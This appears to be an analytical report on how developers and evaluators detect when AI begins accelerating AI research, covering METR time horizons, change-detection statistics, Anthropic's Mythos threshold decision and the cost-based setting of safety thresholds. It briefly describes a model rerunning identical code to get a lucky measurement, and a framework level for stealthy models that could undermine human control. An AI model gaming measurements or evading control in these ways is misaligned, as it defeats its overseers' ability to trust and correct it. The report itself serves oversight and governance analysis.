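The choice of tasks also affects the trend. In the table, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because METR had changed its tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same. Evaluators need to run some of the old models on the new tasks before anyone compares a new model with an old trend.

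#### Levels and rates

The time horizons are less certain than their growth rate. METR's human time for each task is the average of people's successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in these human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

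A consistent error in measuring time horizons affects old and new models alike. If every horizon is really 2.3 times as long as METR estimated, the whole trend line moves up, but the doubling time stays the same. If the horizon doubles every four months, an error of that size in either direction could make a tripwire set at a horizon of, say, 40 hours go off nearly five months early or late, but it would hardly affect a tripwire on the doubling time.

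This is a blog post, and AI wrote nearly all of its code, but the logic is sound for errors that are the same across all tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for errors that grow with difficulty. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, it would have recorded times that were too short for the tasks that only recent models can do, and real growth would be faster than the estimate.

#### The 16-hour ceiling

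Evaluators can measure a 50% time horizon only if the model fails at enough of the longer tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January collection would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

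AISI had the same problem. Its hacking collection had six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest taking 12, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. A model with a 20-hour horizon would score about the same on these tests as one with a 200-hour horizon, so an acceleration could begin beyond the tests' range without appearing on the chart.

Harder tests take time to build, and models improve in the meantime. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. AISI said the network "was solved the first time we used it". At AISI's February rate, time horizons would have more than doubled during those five months.

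METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A baseline for programming can't simply be applied to the other skills that research needs.

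The commentator Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that extrapolating METR's chart greatly overestimates what models can do in real research. He finds that on OpenAI's internal work, the 80% time horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predicted. METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than most jobs. If Naam is right, a tripwire on benchmark progress could raise an alarm well before research had accelerated. This matters less if the threat is a cyberattack, because a cyberattack has a clear test of success.

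### Adding up small departures

Once there is a baseline, someone has to decide when a departure from it is more than chance. The simplest rule is to investigate any model that beats its expected performance by more than a set amount. This works for sudden jumps but misses a run of models that are each only slightly better than expected.

A *cumulative sum*, a method from quality control in factories, can detect such a run. For each new model, the evaluator takes the departure from the expected value, $x_t$, subtracts an allowance $k$ for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, it goes back to zero:

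$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

The alarm goes off when the total passes a limit. With an allowance of 1 and a limit of 2.5, five models might give these results:

| Model | Departure | Departure minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 (instead of −2) |
| 3 | +2 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | +2 | +1 | 2 |
| 5 | +2 | +1 | 3, which triggers the alarm |

No single departure is greater than 2, so a rule that applied the same limit of 2.5 to each model separately would not have raised an alarm. Without the reset to zero, a year of disappointing models could have taken the total to −10, and a real acceleration would have had to make up all of that before it could raise an alarm.

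#### Choosing the allowance and the limit

It helps to measure departures in standard deviations, a unit for the usual scatter around the baseline. If the departures are independent and follow a normal distribution, standard approximations give the average wait for an alarm:

| Allowance and limit | Models per false alarm | Models until an alarm if progress rises by one standard deviation per model |
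|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2.5 | About 700 | About 13 |
| 0.5 and 2 | About 39 | 4 to 5 |

A developer that releases one frontier model per quarter would need more than three years to detect this increase with the stricter settings and a little over a year with the looser ones. The looser settings would also cause a false alarm about once a decade. That seems worth accepting for two years of extra warning if an alarm leads only to an investigation.

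The evaluator must also decide which departures to add up. One option is the difference between each model's gain over its predecessor and the expected gain. If a test happens to overstate one model's capability, the next model's gain will look too small, so these differences aren't independent. The other option is each model's distance from a fixed trend line. A lasting acceleration increases this distance with every release, so the alarm comes sooner. But an error in the line's slope also makes the distance grow. If the true rate had been 0.65 units a year and the line assumed 0.55, models would be 0.2 units above the line after two years without any acceleration.

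### Why a few models a year are not enough

A trend becomes clearer with more models and more time. If models scatter around a straight line with standard deviation $\sigma$, and their release dates are $t_1, t_2, \dots$ with an average of $\bar{t}$, the standard error of the slope is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}}$$

Suppose the baseline is 0.55 units a year, the true rate has just doubled to 1.10, and the scatter is 0.1 units (an invented figure). The 95% range for the new rate would then be:

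| Data since the acceleration began | Estimated rate, in units a year |
|---|---|
| 3 models over six months | 0.55 to 1.65 |
| 5 models over one year | 0.85 to 1.35 |
| 9 models over two years | 1.00 to 1.20 |
| 41 models over one year | 1.00 to 1.20 |

If the pace of progress doubled, the data after six months would still be barely compatible with no acceleration. After a year, it would be clear that progress had accelerated, but not that its pace had fully doubled. Waiting a second year would give the same precision as having eight times as many models in the first year, but by then the models would have made four years of normal progress in two.

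Even these ranges are optimistic, because they assume that the acceleration's start date is known. Ho and colleagues built a detector that also estimates this date, and tested it on simulated data. When every model's progress doubled in speed and the noise was moderate, the detector identified the change within two to three months. But the simulations included dozens of models a year, from 40 to 120 in the tests of how much data the method needs. When there was no acceleration, the detector still reported one 38% of the time on average. Searching for the date that best divides slow progress from fast will often turn up a chance pattern.

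With that many false alarms, an alarm is weak evidence of acceleration. Even if the detector never missed a real acceleration, its likelihood ratio would be $1/0.38 \approx 2.6$, so an alarm would raise a 10% probability of acceleration to about 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the detector alongside other evidence to prompt further investigation.

Real series have far fewer models than the simulations. By January, METR had tested 14 models on its new collection of tasks, of which 11 had been the best available. METR's original report had suggested, from six data points, that progress might have sped up in 2024, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. The January update supported this, but by then the faster trend was about two years old. A few models can also change the estimate for Anthropic. The company had earlier reported a 1.7-fold acceleration, and METR's figure of 1.9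 was higher because it included models Anthropic hadn't yet released, according to Infobae.

AISI's February estimate of the doubling time came from a small sample, but it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. This makes it unlikely that one unusual model created the trend, but it gives little evidence about whether the next few models will follow it.

Developers could get more data and earlier warnings by testing unfinished versions of each model during training, because a model can improve noticeably between versions, as Mythos Preview did in AISI's tests. But versions of one model share most of their training, so ten of them are much less informative than ten separate models. Combining data from several companies also helps, unless only one company has accelerated. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than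 when only a quarter did.

Watching several kinds of evidence can also give an earlier warning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, recommends following several imperfect indicators in real time because annual assessments could be too slow. The indicators include time horizons, results on private benchmarks and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. Researchers may notice that AI has taken over part of their work months before there are enough new models to show the change in a trend.

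## Claude Mythos Preview: a measured acceleration and the search for its cause

In April 2026, while assessing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that its models had begun to improve faster. It investigated and attributed the acceleration to its human researchers, and it decided that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automated research. In November, Anthropic determined that the threshold had been met after all, because of what it expected from future models.

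### How the threshold changed

Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on April 2, five days before the company published the assessment. Like the current version, it required a doubled rate of progress with a plausible link to automation, and it defined a doubling the same way. But it compared progress only with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions.

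In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) made the threshold harder to reach. It added the second baseline, the fastest rate over at least three model generations, and further acceleration now had to seem likely rather than just possible. Anthropic made these changes after discussing what would happen if AI kept overall progress steady while everything else slowed down.

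Suppose progress would have fallen from 15 index points a year to 7, but AI kept it at 15. This counts as a doubling under version 3.1, because AI more than doubled what the rate would have been, but not under version 3.4, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue, with the slowdown cancelling out AI's growing contribution. But the slowdown might also end, for example when new data centres open, and the pace could then double with little warning.

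Anthropic already had relevant evidence when it wrote both versions. Its staff had been using an early Mythos Preview since February 24, and it had measured the acceleration three months before the July version. Anthropic describes the April changes as mostly clarifications, and admits in its notes on the July version that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Nothing in either text suggests that it changed the rules to spare a particular model. Still, a threshold offers less protection if the company can reword it while the measurements are coming in.

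### The slope ratio

To measure the pace of progress, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, based mostly on internal benchmarks. It takes the best-scoring configuration of each Claude model and drops any model that didn't set a new record. It then picks one model as a *breakpoint*, fits a straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and compares their slopes:

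$$\text{slope ratio} = \frac{\text{points per year after the breakpoint}}{\text{points per year before it}}$$

Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint, and the rate of progress after the break was 1.86 to 4.3 times the rate before it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The choice of breakpoint could therefore determine whether the rate seemed to have doubled.

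The highest ratio comes from the shortest period, the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Over so short a time, the release date has a large effect on the slope. Imagine that models had been gaining 15 points a year and that a new one scores 8 points more than its predecessor:

| Time since the previous model (invented figures) | Points per year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 48 | 3.2 |
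| 3 months | 32 | 2.1 |
| 4 months | 24 | 1.6 |

Delaying the launch by two months would halve the ratio, although the model would be exactly the same.

To check the result, Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, and reported that the ratio stayed relatively stable. It also recalculated the index as it would have looked at each earlier release, to see whether every new model had seemed like a break in the trend at the time. But elsewhere in the same assessment, Anthropic wrote that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. The existence of a bend therefore seems much better supported than its size.

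Mythos Preview's score is also uncertain. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the resulting error bars were quite large because few benchmarks were hard enough to test the model properly. The trend up to Opus 4.6 rested on just eight models, a separate weakness that the error bars don't cover.

Anthropic reasons that if overall progress hasn't sped up, AI can't be speeding it up, and that if progress has sped up, someone needs to find out why. A steady pace is weaker reassurance than Anthropic suggests, because AI could be offsetting a slowdown. In April 2026, though, progress had sped up, so the company had to look for the cause.

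### Anthropic's case against AI as the cause

Anthropic denied that AI had doubled the pace of progress, which is a narrower claim than denying that AI had helped at all. It gave four reasons, which it called independent.

Anthropic had interviewed the people behind the research advances it could identify, and they reported no significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic considers this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details of the research are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information, but other readers can't check the claim. The interviews also couldn't cover gains that nobody had identified. If models sped up many experiments slightly by writing the code, for example, the combined effect would be much harder to trace than a single important idea.

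Anthropic also pointed out that any AI that helped to build Mythos Preview must have been an earlier model, so the bend in the index couldn't show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the company was below its threshold, which concerns the pace of progress, whichever model is responsible. It also makes the index a late warning, because any acceleration from Mythos Preview could appear only in the scores of later models.

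In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. Anthropic followed up each one and found that it was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, because it checked only positive claims. Its findings are good evidence that the model wasn't making major discoveries on its own. But reliably carrying out other people's ideas also speeds up research, and METR later attributed much of the acceleration to this.

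The remaining reason was that higher productivity leads to a much smaller increase in progress, which needs some arithmetic to assess.

#### Evidence from daily use

Anthropic gave the most weight to its own daily experience, in which Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. None of the four reasons depends on that experience. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it.

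The model's mistakes help explain this. After making a program faster, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. Outside testers gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. They estimated that an experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to do the same. But the model judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions.

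This evidence shows that the model couldn't replace researchers, which would have been a separate way to meet the threshold. Anthropic also took it as evidence against a dramatic acceleration, assuming that such an acceleration would require a model that could fill many senior roles or was extremely skilled in a few central areas. METR's findings in November cast doubt on that assumption, because progress had nearly doubled in speed while people still directed the research.

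### From productivity to progress

Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without any AI. Anthropic expected a much smaller effect on overall progress, partly because researchers also need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. It estimated that productivity would have to rise about 40-fold to double the rate of progress this way.

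In a simple model, a productivity gain of $u$ multiplies the rate of progress by $u^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the *elasticity*, roughly the percentage by which progress speeds up when productivity rises by 1%. If a 40-fold gain doubles progress, then

$$40^{\varepsilon} = 2, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 40} \approx 0.19$$

and a 4-fold gain multiplies progress by $4^{0.19} \approx 1.3$. Anthropic published neither figure, and reported only that the multiplier was below 2.

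The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a 4-fold speed-up would multiply progress by about 1.75, which implies an elasticity of 0.40. Progress would then double with a gain of less than 6-fold. This matters more as the productivity estimates rise. The 12-fold average that staff reported for Anthropic's best internal model was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. The two elasticities lead to very different results:

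| Reported productivity gain | Progress multiplier, elasticity 0.19 | Progress multiplier, elasticity 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (Mythos Preview) | 1.3 | 1.75 |
| About 6-fold (Mythos 5) | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| About 12-fold (internal model) | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The productivity figures are doubtful because they come from people's guesses about how they would have worked without AI. Kwa (2026) started instead from the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged. They merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree, and nobody else had checked his mathematics. The gain would be smaller if models write longer code than people do. With an elasticity of 0.19, doubling output would speed up progress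 by only 14%.

#### When acceleration sustains itself

The rate of progress can rise and then level off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes this from a rate that keeps rising, using a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Let $A$ be the stock of technology, here the efficiency of AI algorithms, and $\dot{A}$ the rate at which researchers add to it. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% increase in $A$ raises $\dot{A}$ by more than 1%, with research labour held constant.

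This elasticity differs from the one in Anthropic's argument, which measures how much progress responds to researchers' output. If it is 1.2, the growth rate of $A$ rises by 15% every time $A$ doubles. If it is 0.5, the growth rate falls by 29%. Historical estimates are below 1 for AI algorithms and for industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which suggests that steady progress has required ever more research effort.

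AI can change this by adding to the research effort. Suppose the elasticity would be 0.7 without AI's help, and that each 1% improvement in algorithms lets AI systems raise researchers' output by 2% (both figures are invented). With Anthropic's elasticity of 0.19, that adds $0.19 \times 2 = 0.38$, for a total of 1.08, and progress begins to accelerate by itself. Because Anthropic's elasticity is low, AI needs to raise productivity a great deal to double the pace of progress, but a feedback loop is still possible if AI's usefulness grows quickly.

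### One jump or a lasting change

In April, it was unclear whether Mythos Preview was the start of a faster trend or an isolated jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd called it a single data point that might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute, one that Anthropic couldn't sustain.

Later models could help distinguish these possibilities. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of it. If this was an isolated jump, later record-setting models should stay about 5.8 points above the earlier trend. If the rate had doubled, the gap should grow by 13.6 points a year and reach 12.6 points after six months.

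Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the old line, within the usual scatter. That is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview had sped up Anthropic's research, because the company announced Opus 4.7 just nine days after Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 also scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it had no effect on the slope ratio. In May, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 didn't advance the frontier either.

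Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold for AI-driven acceleration, and in its August risk report it again denied that its models had reached it. Still, according to thezvi, the estimated speed-up was at least 1.5-fold in the system card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7-fold in one for a Haiku model. Thezvi considers a single step at Mythos Preview a defensible reading of the public models alone. But METR's data also included three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October, and these did not fit a single step.

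Anthropic came to agree that the trend was "better modeled by a change of slope than the one-time jump". It said so in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, released within days of METR's report and quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The new slope ratio was 1.88 (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28), almost the same as the 1.86 Anthropic had found in April with the break at Opus 4.5. The ratio of 4.3, which depended on two months of progress, proved far too high as an estimate of the lasting trend.

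### How Anthropic came to meet its threshold

In an investigation that Anthropic had invited after its August report, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration since October 2025. This makes Todd's explanation unlikely for the trend as a whole, though extra compute may still have contributed to Mythos Preview's score.

Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thinks hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted so long. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR also found that AI's contribution had grown over time. Anthropic may therefore have been right in April that people were responsible for the first advances, even if AI has driven most of the acceleration since. Readers can't check this properly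 because parts of METR's report are redacted.

METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. But METR found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks that would slow progress over the next year.

If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR estimated, the rate without AI was about 1.18 times the earlier one, so AI multiplied the pace by

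$$\frac{1.9}{1.18} \approx 1.6$$

That matches what an elasticity of 0.19 predicts for a 12-fold gain in productivity, which supports Anthropic's argument from April if the 12-fold figure is accurate. METR warned that the figure isn't firm evidence, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka modelleri kendi kendini daha hızlı eğitmeye başladı*. If the true gain was only 3-fold, the elasticity would be 0.43, and AI would double the pace with a 5-fold gain, compared with about 37-fold if the 12-fold figure is right. Doubts about the survey are therefore no reason to worry less, because if staff overstated their gain by that much, AI would need to improve their productivity by less than a factor of two from here to double the pace, instead of a factor of three.

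These numbers left room for disagreement about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Version 3.4 requires a doubling of both baselines, and the central estimates put the current pace at 1.9 times the earlier rate and 1.6 times the estimated rate without AI. But METR's overall range for the acceleration ran from 1.3 to 3. The policy also counts a doubling that the company expects, so Ajeya Cotra's view that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold can still be right.

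Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 nevertheless concluded that internal use of the model did not double the pace of the company's research. thezvi objected that 32 of the 100 refits of the index gave a ratio of at least 2. This doesn't mean there was a 32% chance that AI had doubled the pace. If Anthropic used the same method as in April, the refits vary only the choice of benchmarks, and they measure the overall pace, including the part that people caused. But with nearly a third of the refits giving a ratio of 2 or more, it is hard to see how Anthropic could have been confident that the true ratio was lower.

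The day after releasing the model, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic had determined that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", as quoted by thezvi. It had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. Anthropic also acknowledged in the filing that it has sometimes identified a significant acceleration only after it had occurred, which is expected with an index that shows a model's contribution only in its successors.

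The determination may have consequences beyond the policy's security and monitoring projects, because Anthropic uses the same threshold to define a "highly capable" model. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, it promises to delay as needed until its own measures match theirs. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies, so it could meet the threshold without knowing whether its promise requires a delay.

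## Where to put the threshold

Reaching its doubling threshold commits Anthropic to keeping and analysing logs, which is a fairly light burden, and may also oblige it to delay a new model, which is a much heavier one. These responses shouldn't have the same threshold. The right threshold for each depends on how burdensome the response is, how much harm it would prevent and how long it takes to prepare.

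### Weighing false alarms against misses

Let $p$ be the probability that the danger is present, given the latest measurement. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a missed signal. A developer who acts risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of $(1-p)C_F$. One who does nothing risks a miss, at an expected cost of $pC_M$. Acting is better when the second cost is greater than the first, which means

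$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

The left side is the odds of danger after the measurement. By Bayes' rule, this equals the odds beforehand times the likelihood ratio. If $\pi$ is the base rate, the developer should act when

$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{C_F}{C_M} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

The last fraction is the odds against the danger before any measurement. With a base rate of 2%, those odds are 49 to 1. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio has to exceed $49/10 = 4.9$. The hypothetical jump in capability from earlier, with a ratio of 9, would justify the response, but the rise in speed, with a ratio of 1.2, would not.

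If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio only has to exceed 0.49. Having no measurement is equivalent to a ratio of 1, so the developer should respond before running any test. Testing is still useful, because a reassuring result can justify ending the response. In the same example, finding no capability jump has a ratio of $0.1/0.9 = 0.11$, which is low enough to justify that, but finding no rise in speed has a ratio of 0.8, which is too high.

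The cost of a miss is the harm the response would have prevented, minus what the response would have cost. Suppose a danger would do $10 billion of damage and a safeguard against it costs $100 million. If the safeguard prevents 90% of the damage, a miss costs $8.9 billion and the required ratio is 0.55. If it prevents only 10%, a miss costs $0.9 billion and the required ratio is 5.4. So even a terrible danger justifies a low threshold only if the response would work.

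#### From a likelihood ratio to a score

A developer still has to turn the required ratio into a score on a test. Imagine that harmless models score 50 on average and dangerous ones 70, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The likelihood ratio of a score $x$ is then

$$e^{0.2(x-60)}$$

The table applies invented figures to three responses, assuming that 2% of models are dangerous. A score of 60 is equally probable for a dangerous model and a harmless one, and every 3.5 points above that doubles the ratio of the first probability to the second. Each response would prevent a further $1 billion of harm, net of its own cost.

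| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Ratio needed | Score at which to act | Harmless models that trigger it | Dangerous models it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the model from the internet | $10 million | 0.49 | 56 | 26% | 9% |
| Monitor everything the model does | $100 million | 4.9 | 68 | 4% | 42% |
| Stop training for several months | $1 billion | 49 | 79 | 0.2% | 83% |

The more a response disrupts development, the higher its threshold should be. A rule for stopping training can be reasonable even if it misses five dangerous models in six, because the developer would already have isolated most of those models from the internet at a lower threshold. With only one threshold, the developer would either stop training for a quarter of all harmless models or leave most of the dangerous ones connected to the internet.

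OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar approach in the company's own monitoring. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Pausing one run does little harm, so uncertainty about the alarm is enough to justify it.

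### Who pays for each error

The threshold set by the cost rule depends on whose costs are counted. A developer bears most of the cost of its own false alarms, while the public bears much of the harm from a miss. If a false alarm costs $100 million and a miss does $10 billion of damage, the required ratio is 0.49. But if a miss would cost the developer only $1 billion, through lawsuits and lost customers, the ratio based on its own costs is 4.9. Even an honest company will therefore set its threshold too high if it considers only its own interests.

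Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, conclude that regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, but encourage companies to experiment with their own limits in the meantime.

Competition raises the developer's threshold further. Suppose $80 million of the $100 million cost of a pause is business lost to rivals. The developer bears that loss, but society mostly doesn't. A rule that made every company pause together would cut the developer's cost to $20 million and its required ratio from 4.9 to 0.98. Because that ratio is below 1, the developer would want to respond even without a measurement.

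This is a good argument for shared thresholds, and OpenAI makes a version of it. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and says this hurt its competitive position. It complains of making such decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". The argument can be right even though OpenAI has an obvious interest in binding its competitors.

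The cost may also be smaller than developers fear. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day it postponed training its next flagship model until January. Investors didn't treat the delay as a disaster, though one day's share price is weak evidence and they may have had other reasons to buy.

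False alarms also harm customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Through the API, the connection that other companies' software uses, the task stops. A false alarm therefore does less harm in ChatGPT, and a rule that weighs this harm would allow a more sensitive alarm there.

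### How large the safety buffer should be

The cost rule assumes that a developer can respond as soon as the alarm goes off. Safeguards take time to build, and models improve in the meantime, so the alarm has to go off below the dangerous level. The size of the safety buffer is

$$b = g\,(t_{\text{test}} + t_{\text{prepare}}) + m$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of the indicator, $t_{\text{test}}$ is the time between tests, $t_{\text{prepare}}$ is the time needed to prepare safeguards, and $m$ is a margin for measurement error.

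The time between tests matters because a model can score just under the alert level and pass it the next day. With quarterly tests, nobody would notice for three months. If safeguards then take six months to prepare, capability will have grown for nine months since passing the alert level. At 15 index points a year, roughly the rate of Anthropic's models before their progress sped up, the buffer has to be $15 \times 0.75 = 11.25$ points, before any margin for error. If growth doubles to 30 points a year, the buffer has to be 22.5 points.

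A developer who planned for 15 points a year and got 30 would use up the 11.25 points in four and a half months. In the worst case, the first three months would pass before the next test, leaving six weeks for six months of work. The growth rate in the formula should therefore be the fastest that seems plausible over the coming year, not the average of past years. This is especially important when the threat is AI speeding up AI research, because faster growth is then part of the danger.

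Developers can also shrink the buffer they need, by testing more often or by preparing safeguards earlier:

| Time between tests | Time to prepare safeguards | Buffer at 15 points a year | Buffer at 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 11.25 | 22.5 |
| 1 month | 6 months | 8.75 | 17.5 |
| 3 months | 1 month | 5 | 10 |
| 1 month | 1 month | 2.5 | 5 |

Monthly tests save only 2.5 points at the slower rate, while having safeguards almost ready saves 6.25. Preparing safeguards before any alarm therefore does more good here than extra testing, though it wastes money if the danger never arrives.

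#### Margins for error and surprise

The margin $m$ depends on how precise the test is. If scores have a standard error of 2 points, a model will score at least 3.3 points below its true capability about one time in twenty. To guard against all but those cases, the developer would add 3.3 points to the buffer, for a total of about 14.5. This margin covers only random error. It doesn't cover poor elicitation, which repeated tests won't reveal because it lowers every score.

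Capability also grows in steps, because developers release one model at a time. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend, so a similar jump would use up about half of an 11.25-point buffer, in addition to what ordinary growth uses. Testing models during training makes the steps smaller. Google DeepMind has a related procedure, a "material capability change assessment", to help decide whether a new version of a model has gained meaningful abilities.

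Choosing where to measure the buffer from is harder, because nobody knows which index score is dangerous. A developer who thinks the dangerous level is 170, but could be wrong by ten points in either direction, should measure the buffer from 160. With a buffer of 14.5 points, the alert level would be 145.5. Developers might pass that well over a year before reaching the dangerous level, so only responses that take little money or effort would make sense that early.

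If the buffer proves too small, a developer can still gain time by pausing. This reduces the growth rate in the formula to zero for that developer's own models, but the developer gives up much more than it would have by preparing earlier. OpenAI had to pause in the summer of 2026.

### Google DeepMind's graded levels

Google DeepMind builds its safety policy around *Critical Capability Levels*. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Before releasing a model that has reached a relevant level, the company reviews a detailed argument that it has made the risks manageable. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, it also conducts this review before large-scale internal use, because such models could do damage without being released.

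*Alert thresholds* are set below these levels, and reaching one is an early sign that a model may be approaching a critical level. They act as a safety buffer, though they aren't called one, and Flynn and colleagues say the company applies some safeguards before a model reaches the critical level.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added *Tracked Capability Levels* to catch less extreme risks sooner. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's team, explains how they differ from alert thresholds, which they resemble. While an alert threshold warns that severe harm may be getting closer, a tracked level marks an ability that could already cause significant but not severe harm. Reaching a tracked level leads to a proportionate assessment and safeguards of its own.

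The cost rule supports this arrangement. If the harm and the cost of the response are both a tenth as large, their ratio stays the same, so the company should respond to equally strong evidence. If it had only the critical levels, it might do too little about moderate harms or apply its most expensive safeguards to them.

The wording is less convincing. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the tracked and critical levels differ only in that one refers to "significant" harm and the other to "severe" harm. The GovAI post points out that the policy doesn't explain what this difference means in practice. Two evaluators could therefore agree on what a model can do but disagree about which level it has reached.

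A model reaches the other tracked level if its stealth and its awareness of its own situation mean that significant damage to human control "cannot be ruled out". The GovAI post calls this definition notably vague, because nobody has said which tests would show that a model meets it, and considers the level arguably the most important to get right. The wording puts the burden of proof on the company, which is sensible when failing to detect such a model would be very harmful. But as tests lose their ability to rule out this damage, the level could come to include nearly every new model.

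### How OpenAI reached its decision on Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has two levels with different responses. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The framework calls for halting development of a "Critical" model until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

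A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, neither of which specifies a test score. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

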